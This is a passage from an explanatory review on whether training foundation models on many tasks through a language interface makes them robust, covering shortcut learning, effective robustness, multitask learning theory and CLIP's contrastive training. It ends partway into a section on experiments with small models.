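# Do training on many tasks and a common language interface make foundation models robust?

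## The argument and the terms it uses

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then applied to many different tasks. Examples include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and CLIP, its 2021 image-text model. The older practice was to collect labelled examples of a single task, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. Models built that way often did well on the test but much worse on data from other sources. One explanation is that their training was too narrow. This suggests an argument for foundation models, which is that a model that learns very many tasks, all posed in ordinary language, should stop relying on the accidental cues in any one dataset.

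### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, shows how narrow training can go wrong. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To get training data, researchers pay crowd workers to write hypotheses. A worker can easily write an entailed hypothesis by copying the premise and deleting some words. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, report that, as a result, entailed hypotheses are shorter on average than neutral ones, and overlap in wording is a good predictor of entailment.

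A model can then score well by counting shared words. Given the premise "the lawyer thanked the judge" and the hypothesis "the judge thanked the lawyer", such a model will answer "entailment", because every word matches. Word overlap here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Many papers call this a spurious feature. Models also rely on words such as "never" and "no", which often occur with the label "contradiction" in inference datasets. Image classifiers use shortcuts too, such as recognising a cow by the pasture behind it. A model has a task-specific bias when it relies on shortcuts or conventions peculiar to one task's dataset.

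The usual test cannot reveal this, because the same crowd workers wrote both the training and the test examples. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the data a model is later used on differs from the data it learned from. Formally, this means P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. The usual test assumes the two are equal. A shift can occur even when the sentences look ordinary, if shared words go with entailment less often than before. Researchers built this kind of shift into HANS, a test set for word overlap and two related heuristics. Du and colleagues cite a drop of more than 20% in accuracy for BERT-base, a widely used language model of the period, from in-distribution tests (data like the training data) to out-of-distribution tests (data unlike it).

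Newer models have this problem too. *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (September 2026) proposes a training method against shortcuts in robot foundation models and reports gains on unfamiliar visual conditions across four architectures.

### The argument step by step

The case for training on many tasks through language has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A single dataset rewards shortcuts. A shortcut lowers the training error as well as a sound feature does, and it is often easier to learn.
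2. A shortcut that serves one task seldom serves many. Word overlap helps with inference and is no use for translation, so a model that has to do both gains less from it.
3. Language lets one model take on all the tasks. A sentence can identify the task the user wants, and the answer can be text as well, so no task needs its own output layer.
4. So a model trained on very many tasks, all posed in language, learns features that hold up elsewhere.

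Premise 1 has good support. Du and colleagues collect evidence for it, including an analysis of reading-comprehension models that learned a shortcut in the first few training iterations, which then made it harder for them to learn anything better.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. The same survey lists word overlap as a shortcut in natural language inference, question answering and reading comprehension. Datasets made through similar crowd work can share faults, and adding more such tasks would then strengthen the shortcut. The benefit of training on many tasks therefore depends on how different they are, which a count of tasks does not measure.

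There is also a tension between premises 2 and 3. If the instruction identifies the task, a large enough model can count shared words for inference and do something else for translation. The training error does not penalise this. The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that a model learns one shared, sound feature more readily than a separate shortcut for each task. That may be true, because the tasks compete for the same parameters, but only experiments or theory can settle how networks learn in this case.

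### Where the argument comes from

Multitask training, in which one model learns several tasks at once and shares most or all of its parameters among them, is much older than foundation models. *Adaptor* (2022), a paper about software for training language models on several objectives, traces it to Rich Caruana's 1997 work. It also gives the usual intuition that a model that has to satisfy several cost functions is less prone to the weaknesses of a specific task and may pick up properties of language that all the tasks share. The paper claims better robustness only "under some circumstances".

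The language interface came later, in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), which rewrote every example from ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, as a question, a context and an answer. The question identifies the task ("What is the translation from English to German?"), and one network with no task-specific parts learned all ten. The team hoped that learning to answer related questions would let a model do tasks it had not been trained on. On a relation-extraction test about kinds of relation absent from the training data, the best joint model scored 34.7, compared with 15.6 for a network trained on that task alone. The joint model did worse than single-task networks on English-to-German translation (13.7 compared with 25.5) and on turning questions into database queries (58.7 compared with 72.6). Joint training helped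 most where the test contained something new, which is consistent with the argument, but this evidence comes from one dataset and the losses on other tasks were large.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They called the systems of the day "narrow experts" and wanted to replace them with "competent generalists". They wrote that those systems were brittle under slight changes in the data or the task specification, and stated a "suspicion" that training on single tasks with single-domain datasets was a major reason. At the time this was only a plausible explanation, which they used to motivate a different way of training.

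Later in 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* introduced T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. A short prefix on the input names the task. The model generates even classification labels as text, so its developers had to consider what to do if it produced "hamburger" when the only valid answers were labels such as "entailment" and "neutral". They still allowed for separate fine-tuning on each task, which means training the finished model further on one narrower dataset. T5 therefore has the common interface but does not depend on it to handle tasks it has never seen.

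In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) criticized fine-tuning. They gave the clearest early statement of premise 1, arguing that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows as the model becomes more expressive and the training data become narrower. Standard practice did both, by building a model large enough to absorb a huge corpus and then fine-tuning it on one small dataset, so high benchmark scores might exaggerate what the model could do. But the concern about expressiveness also applies to GPT-3, which at 175 billion parameters was ten times larger than any earlier non-sparse language model. Any reduction in the risk therefore has to come entirely from the breadth of the data.

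OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, extended the argument to images. According to the announcement, vision models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who studies only past papers for an exam. CLIP cannot do this, because researchers can test it on a benchmark without training it on that benchmark's data. This argument differs slightly from the multitask one because it attributes robustness to what the model has not seen, and a model trained on one broad task could be robust for the same reason.

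By 2022 the interface had become an idea in its own right. In *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces*, Hao, Song and colleagues (2022) proposed the language model as a "universal task layer" to which other networks for images or text could connect. They wrote that any task would fit as long as someone can describe its predictions in words.

### How GPT-3 does a task from a prompt

GPT-3 predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that followed. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all t.

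The user specifies a task by writing a text that the right answer would naturally continue. Brown and colleagues distinguish three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the item to work on. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model can read at once, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any adaptation happens while it processes the prompt. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

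GPT-3 trained on many tasks without being given a list of them, because web text is full of passages that happen to be instances of tasks. A page may quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model has to translate to predict the English words well. Predicting the printed answers to a quiz takes question answering, and predicting the star rating at the end of a review takes sentiment analysis. The model has one training objective, but to lower its error on varied text it has to get better at many tasks, mixed together in unknown proportions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the later model T0, calls this implicit multitask learning an "influential hypothesis". It adds that some common tasks probably appear in web text in explicit form, in which case the model has trained on them directly.

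When someone claims that GPT-3 can do "new" tasks, it matters whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave this question open.

They also write that the zero-shot setting avoids spurious correlations unless those run broadly through the whole pre-training corpus. A habit shared by most people who write on the web is a shortcut that more text of the same kind won't remove. Few-shot prompts add another risk, because a handful of examples is a very narrow dataset. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task whose prompts asked about bets. In every worked example, the sign of the outcome matched the sign of the expected value. On test items where good bets lost or bad ones won, small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones followed the accidental pattern and were consistently wrong.

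### How CLIP matches images to sentences

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks from scratch on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Training on such text instead of a fixed list of class labels is called language supervision.

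Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives an N × N table of similarities. The similarity of image i and text j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. If sᵢⱼ is that number, the probability that text j belongs to image i is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch. Training raises this probability for the N true pairs and so lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from texts to images, and the loss is the average of the two. With N at 32,768, every picture competes for its caption against 32,767 wrong ones.

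CLIP classifies images by the same matching. To sort photographs of dogs and cats, the user supplies "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closer to the image's. The text encoder in effect creates a new classifier from the class names, with no labelled images or new output layer.

Words have an advantage over examples because they can state a concept directly. Radford and colleagues point out that an image contains many things, so a single labelled image leaves it unclear which of them the label refers to. Across 20 datasets, CLIP given only class names matched the average accuracy of a classifier trained on CLIP's features with four labelled images per class.

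But a name can be ambiguous too. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers, uses the name "crane" for both a class of construction machines and a class of birds. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Ambiguity about the task is harder to repair. When several descriptions of an image are correct, each for a different task, CLIP is biased towards one task over the others, according to *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022). Premise 3 is that language identifies the task, but a list of class names does not always do so.

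Whether CLIP counts as a multitask model depends on how one defines a task. Radford and colleagues suggest viewing every training step as a small, randomly created classification dataset, with 32,768 classes defined in words and one example of each. CLIP has then trained on an enormous number of tasks, but one can equally say that it trained on the single task of matching images with text, over an enormous variety of images. The mathematics is the same either way, so CLIP's success alone cannot show that the number of tasks caused it.

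### Three outcomes and three possible causes

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and good results on one do not carry over to the rest.

- Shifted inputs: the task stays the same and the data change, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise sketches of the same objects.
- New tasks: the model has to do something that its training left out. Researchers test this with a held-out task, one that they deliberately keep out of training.
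- Reworded instructions: the task and the data stay the same, and only the phrasing or format of the request changes. The resulting change in performance is the model's prompt sensitivity.

A zero-shot score can bear on robustness to new tasks, shifted inputs or prompt wording, so papers easily mix these up. Radford and colleagues say that it is hard to name the real-world task that a general-purpose image benchmark measures, so zero-shot accuracy on such a benchmark is better evidence of robustness to shifted inputs than of generalization to new tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* treats generalization to new tasks and robustness to prompt wording as separate research questions.

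A language interface can itself be a weakness, because a model that takes instructions can be sensitive to their wording, while a model with a fixed output layer takes no instructions. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that CLIP's classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error. T5's developers, in contrast, found that the exact wording of a prefix had limited impact, presumably because a model fine-tuned on a fixed prefix can treat it as a label. Wording also affects language models used as agents that call software tools. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), a base model scored 84.2 with the original interface, 79.2 with typos added and 84.5 with a redundant tool added.

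The argument is that training on many tasks and a language interface make foundation models robust. But CLIP and GPT-3 were also trained on diverse data, which could also explain their robustness. OpenAI's researchers built CLIP's dataset by searching for images paired with text that contained any of 500,000 queries, so the images cover far more subjects and styles than ImageNet's. GPT-3's corpus is similarly broad.

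Diverse training data can improve robustness even without a language interface. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They paid particular attention to natural shifts, which come from unmodified images collected in a different way, as opposed to synthetic ones such as added blur or noise. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The models sorted images into fixed classes and had no language interface, so anyone who credits language for CLIP's robustness has to show a gain beyond what diverse data provides.

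### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness, because a better model tends to do better on both standard and shifted data. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first.

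Their solution is effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a set of baseline models, in their case 78 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Plot each one's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on shifted data, rescale the axes, and for several natural shifts the points lie close to a straight line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the calculation out:

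logit(predicted out-of-distribution accuracy) = w × logit(in-distribution accuracy) + b

effective robustness = actual out-of-distribution accuracy − predicted out-of-distribution accuracy

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the range, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain. Linear regression on the baseline models gives w and b.

In an invented case with w = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 75% in-distribution accuracy has logit(0.75) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Subtracting 0.5 leaves about 0.60, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 64.5%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is about 5.5 points. A second model scores 90% in distribution and 85% on the shifted data. It also drops 5 points, but the line predicts 84.5% for it, so its effective robustness is only about half a point.

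Measured effective robustness has often been small. On natural dataset shifts, Taori and colleagues found 1.5 points for several models trained on a billion Instagram images and 1.1 for one trained on a collection of 300 million images. Another model trained on the same collection scored −0.23, so a large training set alone does not guarantee effective robustness.

Papers differ in how they process accuracies before fitting the line, but they interpret the result the same way. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages accuracy over several shifted versions of ImageNet. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) replaces the logit with the probit, a similar rescaling based on the normal distribution.

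A model can have positive effective robustness and still not be useful. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same networks without this training. Their effective robustness was positive only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes.

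The method also requires a linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two for everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones for some synthetic shifts and a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that do better on the standard test do worse on shifted data. Shortcut features can also have this effect, which is a drawback in a measure meant to help detect reliance on them.

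For foundation models, the hardest choice is which test set's accuracy to put on the horizontal axis. ImageNet is in-distribution data for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for a model trained on captioned web images. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly seemed more robust when the axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when it showed accuracy on a YFCC test set. Each group looked better when the reference test matched the other group's training data, because a model scores lower on an unfamiliar reference test and the line then predicts a lower shifted accuracy, which is easier to exceed. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. In a parallel comparison on small images, ImageNet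 models appeared to have an advantage of 3.9 points on one shifted test set when the only reference was CIFAR-10, the other group's training source. The advantage fell to 0.6 points when the fit included both references.

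## What theory shows about training on many tasks

Well before anyone measured effective robustness, researchers had worked out the mathematics of multitask training, mostly to learn how much labelled data it saves. Their results give conditions under which features learned on some tasks also work for others. There is less theory on whether training on many tasks removes shortcuts, and some of the results are unfavourable.

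### What shared features save

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) models tasks as random draws from an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. For example, one task might be to decide whether an image shows the letter A, and the environment contains a similar task for every other character. Correcting small rotations helps with all of them. A learner that sees many of these tasks can discover this step, while a learner that sees only one will probably learn something specific to that task.

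Suppose the learner looks for features that suit the whole environment and fits a simple predictor for each task on top of them. For neural-network features, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

a + b/n,

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. Take a = 100 and b = 10,000 and ignore constant factors. One task alone needs 10,100 examples, ten tasks need 1,100 each, and a thousand tasks need 110 each. The total does not fall, but the tasks split the cost of finding the features. For the features to work on new tasks as well, the number of training tasks has to be large enough, and the bound on that number grows in proportion to b. Baxter also describes a 1998 experiment that trained a distance measure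 on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

More examples per task cannot fully replace more tasks. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) gives separate error bounds for the training tasks and for new ones. With T tasks and n examples of each, the error from estimating the shared features typically falls as 1/√(nT) on the training tasks, but only as 1/√T on new tasks. In the extreme case where each task has only one possible example, extra examples are copies, so T tasks amount to T data points.

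Sharing features does not always help either. If K is the number of shared features and d the dimension of the data, then with very many tasks the main term of the bound is √(K/d) times the standard bound for learning each task separately. Sharing therefore gains almost nothing when d is close to K. It helps most when the inputs have many dimensions and only a few directions matter.

Maurer and colleagues give the example of tasks that each divide a sphere in d dimensions into two halves. With d = 10,000 and 100 examples per task, their formula implies that any method that learns each task alone, and does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, will misclassify at least about 31% of points with 95% probability. Shared learning removes the effect of the high dimension only once the number of tasks is far above K²d, where K is the number of shared features. For five features, K²d is 250,000.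 Even with unlimited tasks, the upper bound on the shared learner's error in this example stays above 50%. The bounds are therefore useful for predicting how error scales, but they are a poor guide to its size.

### What makes a set of tasks diverse

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, gave a formal meaning to the idea that variety matters more than number. In their model, the answer to each task is a task-specific function f applied to shared features h(x). The learner estimates h from t tasks with n examples each and then learns a new task from m examples. Up to logarithmic factors, its extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most of the order of

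(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F)/m).

C(H) measures the complexity of the set of possible features h, C(F) measures the complexity of the set of possible task-specific functions f, and ν measures task diversity. With plenty of training data, the left-hand term becomes negligible, and the new task needs only enough examples to fit f. A learner starting from scratch also has to learn h.

To define ν, compare the true features h with some wrong features h′. Let D_train be the average extra loss from using h′ on the training tasks, and D_new the worst extra loss from using it on any new task of interest, each time with the best task-specific function on top. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′,

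D_new ≤ D_train/ν + ε.

In other words, any fault in the features that would hurt performance on a new task must also cause noticeable errors on the training tasks. If ν is small, the features can give almost no error on the training tasks and still fail on a new one.

When each task is a weighted sum of the features, ν depends on how evenly the tasks cover them. Suppose there are two features, shape and colour, and 100 tasks. If 50 tasks use only shape and 50 use only colour, ν is about 0.5. If 99 use only shape and one uses only colour, ν is about 0.01 and the left-hand term of the bound is 50 times larger, even though there are still 100 tasks. If no task uses colour, ν is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. As Tripuraneni and colleagues point out, if no training task depends on a component of the true features, a learner cannot distinguish that component from a spurious one.

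### Which new data the guarantees cover

Baxter's guarantee applies to new tasks from the same environment as the training tasks, and only on average. It limits how common bad cases can be, but not how badly the model does on them. For example, if the average training error is 4% and the bound adds a margin of one percentage point, then at most 10% of new tasks can be so unsuitable that even the best available predictor gets half the answers wrong.

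Tripuraneni and colleagues use the diversity condition in place of the assumption that the new task is a random draw. They also assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every task, including the new one, and that the learner can represent the true features. Many shifts, such as from photographs to sketches, violate the assumption about inputs.

The bounds also measure error on data drawn in the same way as each task's training data. If shared words predict entailment in both the training and test data, then counting shared words lowers the error and counts as a good feature under the theory. The classical results therefore apply to only one of the three kinds of robustness, success on new tasks, and only when the new tasks resemble the old ones. The claim that multitask training removes shortcuts needs a separate argument.

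### Elimination and its hidden premise

The usual argument is that adding tasks rules out shortcuts. Suppose a given shortcut has a 50% chance of predicting the training labels in any one task, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it works in all of 10 tasks is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Of 1,000 such shortcuts, about one on average would work in all 10 tasks, and with 20 tasks the expected number falls to about 0.001. A sound feature works in every task, so fewer shortcuts match it as the number of tasks grows.

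This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent. If all 10 come from the same crowd workers or the same websites, the shortcut may be in all of them or in none, and the probability that it survives stays near 0.5. If they come from two unrelated sources, with five tasks each, the probability is 0.25. Even a 10% chance of a common source raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent tasks. The probability therefore depends on the number of independent sources. Real datasets are not independent, since word overlap works as a shortcut in at least three kinds of language task.

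Even when tasks are independent, a large enough model can use the instruction to apply a separate shortcut to each one. Suppose ten tasks share one sound feature, which gives 85% accuracy on each of them. Each task also has its own shortcut, which gives 95% on that task and 50% on the other nine. A model with room for only one feature does best with the sound one, because any single shortcut averages 54.5% across the ten tasks. A model with room for ten features can store all ten shortcuts, use the instruction to pick the right one, and average 95% on the training data. Training on many tasks therefore eliminates the shortcuts in the small model but not in the large one, which has the better training score.

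Training on many tasks therefore eliminates shortcuts only if the model's capacity is small compared with the number of available shortcuts, or if training forces the tasks to share features. Foundation models have enormous capacity, which makes elimination less likely, but they also train on far more than ten tasks. Gradient descent may also be biased toward shared features for reasons that the bounds above do not cover, so it is important to test multitask training on data with known shortcuts.

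### Cues borrowed from other tasks

Multitask training could also make a model less robust. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, note that a shared network has to encode every feature that any of its tasks needs. A sound feature for one task can be a shortcut for another. A model that learns to recognise both cows and scenes has to represent pastures, and it can then use the pasture to identify the cow. A model trained only to recognise cows might also learn to represent pastures, but its task doesn't require it to.

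Their proof uses two tasks with labels Y_a and Y_b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A factor F_a in the input carries the evidence for task a, and F_b carries the evidence for task b. The two labels agree with probability m, which can differ between training and use. The best possible classifier for task a on the training data then satisfies

P(Y_a | F_a, F_b) ∝ exp(Y_a β_a F_a) × [m·exp(Y_a β_b F_b) + (1 − m)·exp(−Y_a β_b F_b)],

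where β_a and β_b are the weights that each factor deserves in its own task. If m = 0.5, the bracket has the same value for both labels and F_b drops out. For any other m, the classifier uses F_b. Suppose m = 0.9, F_a is uninformative in some image, and F_b makes it certain that Y_b = +1. The classifier will then give Y_a = +1 a probability of 90%. If the labels agree only 10% of the time in later use, it will be wrong in nine out of ten such cases. With limited data, some weight on F_b can remain even when m = 0.5, because the model fits noise.

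However, the formula describes the best classifier given the whole input, and a model trained on task a alone would gain just as much from F_b. The formula therefore does not show that multitask training is the cause. Hu and colleagues assume that single-task training can leave F_b out of the representation, since nothing requires the network to encode it. This is plausible, but it concerns what networks tend to learn, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

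The two experiments use artificial data in which the correlation between the tasks changes after training. Multi-SEM consists of generated numerical factors. Multi-MNIST consists of images with two digits side by side, and reading each digit is a separate task. The spurious score uses gradients to measure what share of the model's sensitivity is to factors irrelevant to the task.

| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Spurious score |
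|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM | Single-task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM | Multitask | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST | Single-task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 0.261 |
| Multi-MNIST | Multitask | 98.7% | 84.6% | 0.328 |

The multitask models fitted the training data slightly better but did worse afterwards, so interference between tasks during training does not fully explain the result. The network that read the right-hand digit relied more on pixels from the left-hand digit. When Hu and colleagues added more tasks to Multi-SEM, validation accuracy fell and reliance on irrelevant factors rose, the opposite of what elimination predicts. But the single-task models also had spurious scores well above zero, so the difference is one of degree.

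Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, replaces the single shared network with several modules. One penalty discourages the modules from encoding overlapping information, and another encourages each task to use only a few of them. A third applies when a module's usefulness for a task differs between two sets of data, such as the training and validation sets, on the assumption that a valid feature helps equally in both. In a film-rating dataset, a module that an ordinary multitask model used for children's films responded to the words "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suspect that the word "club" linked these words to children's titles. With MT-CRL, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

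Across five benchmarks with shifts between training and test data, MT-CRL improved on ordinary multitask training by 5.5% on average. Single-task training was 2.7% worse than ordinary multitask training on average. It was 3.3% better on Multi-MNIST but did worse on three of the five benchmarks, including NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, where it was 12.2% worse. Borrowed cues thus hurt performance, but on most of these datasets the benefits of sharing were larger. Hu and colleagues concede that existing multitask datasets do not record how the correlation between tasks changes, so their real-data tests only approximate the situation in the proof.

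### When the labels have a common cause

In *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, Makino, Geras and Cho (2022) study the same weakness as a problem of cause and effect. For example, one task might be to detect hats in indoor photographs of people, and another to detect scarves. The season affects both, because people wear them together in winter, but it does not otherwise affect an indoor picture. A model trained in winter can treat a visible scarf as evidence for a hat, which misleads it when the season changes and the link between the labels changes too.

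Their correction applies after training and leaves the model's parameters alone. An ordinary multitask model picks the most probable hat label and the most probable scarf label separately. Makino and colleagues instead choose the pair of labels (y, y′) that maximises

log P(y | x) + log P(y′ | x) − α log P(y, y′),

where P(y, y′) is how often the pair occurred in the training data and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary prediction. At α = 1 it removes the influence of the training frequencies entirely.

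Suppose that 45% of people in the training data wore both a hat and a scarf, 45% wore neither, 5% wore only a hat, and 5% wore only a scarf. For a new image, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a hat and 0.95 to a scarf, so the ordinary prediction is both. With α = 1, that pair scores 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.45 ≈ 1.5, while a scarf without a hat scores 0.3 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 5.7. The prediction changes to a scarf without a hat because the model's probability for the hat is lower than the rate in training, where 90% of scarf wearers also wore a hat.

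Makino and colleagues report better robustness to changes in the label distribution with four multitask methods on two image datasets. But the right α depends on how different the future data will be, which their main analysis assumes is known. In practice, they suggest using the largest α with an acceptable loss of ordinary accuracy. The method also needs an estimate of how often every combination of labels occurs. Twenty yes-or-no tasks have more than a million combinations, so the method would not extend easily to the range of tasks that a foundation model handles.

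In both papers, the model learns several labels for the same inputs. A language model learns most of its tasks from different texts, and a passage to translate seldom also has an entailment label. The problems that correlated labels cause in these papers therefore apply less directly to GPT-3, although tasks in its corpus may well share topics, authors and phrasing.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

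In the classical theory, a learner fits a new predictor for each new task. GPT-3 instead works from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. To study it, they train small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) on linear regression, where each task is a weight vector w. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs x and outputs y = w·x, possibly with noise, and the model has to predict the output for one more x.

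Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, varied the number of different weight vectors in the training data and found a threshold. Below it, the transformer behaved as if the training tasks were the only ones possible and failed on new ones. Above it, the transformer solved new regression tasks and behaved much like ridge regression, a standard method that allows for any weight vector. An ideal learner of the training data would still have treated the training tasks as the only possibilities, so the model had to depart from the best fit to its training distribution to succeed on new tasks. Elimination similarly requires a model that does not store a separate rule for every task.

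The number of tasks is still a crude measure of diversity, since a thousand weight vectors could all point in similar directions. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) define diversity by the directions the tasks cover. They draw weight vectors from several groups, each with its own low-dimensional subspace, and all the subspaces share some directions.

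In three dimensions, one group of tasks might use only directions 1 and 2, and another only directions 1 and 3. The task w = (0, 1, 1) belongs to neither group, but it combines directions that training covered. Kwon and colleagues prove that their model can handle such tasks, even when they have zero probability under the training distribution. If a new task depends on a fourth direction that no training task used, the model fails, with an error that depends on the angle between the new task's subspace and the training subspaces. Tripuraneni and colleagues similarly require the training tasks to cover the features that a new task needs.

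The shared directions also speed up training. During training for in-context learning, the loss often hardly moves for a long period and then drops suddenly. In the analysis, the model spends most of that period learning the directions that all groups share, then learns the remaining ones quickly. Training on overlapping groups makes this period shorter than it is when tasks are drawn from one distribution over the same total space.

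The proofs cover a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine parts of their input, and the analysis of speed covers only two groups of tasks. Kwon and colleagues report experiments in which the results also hold for nonlinear transformers and nonlinear functions. Extending the results to natural language is a much larger step, because nobody can list the directions that web text covers or check whether a new request lies within them. Kwon and colleagues cite a recent finding that in-context learning on language data generally succeeds only in distribution.

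### Why captions might help

None of these results involves language. Baxter's environment and the regression tasks would be the same if each task were identified by a number, so they give no reason to expect a language interface to improve robustness more than any other way of naming the task. Captions could still help by giving an image model more information than class labels do.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) propose two mechanisms for the robustness of models trained like CLIP, one of which they call intra-class contrasting. A classifier learns to give every picture of a cow the same label, so it can rely on whatever cue most easily separates cows from other classes, including grass. CLIP also learns to match each cow picture to its own caption and reject the captions of other cows in the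 batch. Grass does little to distinguish two cows that both stand on it, so this training encourages the model to learn features that vary among cows, such as colour, posture or head shape.

The other mechanism is inter-class feature sharing, in which details in the captions of one class improve what the model learns about another. If captions of dogs, houses and cars sometimes mention grass, the model can learn grass as a feature separate from cows and is less likely to merge the two. An ordinary classifier doesn't get this help, because a class label such as "dog" never mentions the grass.

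The proofs use linear encoders and simplified data in which features are either sound or spurious, whereas CLIP's encoders are deep networks. Contrasting examples within a class favours features that vary a lot within it, which improves robustness only if those features are sound. If the background varies more than the animal does, contrasting would favour the background. Both mechanisms also depend on the captions. If every caption reads "a photo of a cow", the captions neither distinguish one cow from another nor mention details that cows share with other classes, so they carry no more information than a label. If the theory is right, any benefit from language supervision should grow with the detail in the captions. Researchers can test this by training on the same images with more or less detailed captions.

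## Experiments with small models trained on several tasks

Small experiments can test the effect of adding tasks more directly than comparisons of released models such as CLIP and GPT-3. Researchers train a network on one task, train the same network again with other tasks added, and compare the two on difficult data. Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2023, and their models are tiny by current standards. BERT-base, for example, has 110 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Adding tasks often adds data too, and only some of the experiments avoid this by adding tasks that use the same inputs.

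### Rare counterexamples in language data

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on extra tasks stops a model from relying on shared words. For natural language inference, one of their target tasks, they trained on MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs, and tested on HANS. The HANS templates produce pairs of sentences that share words even though the first doesn't entail the second, like the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge.

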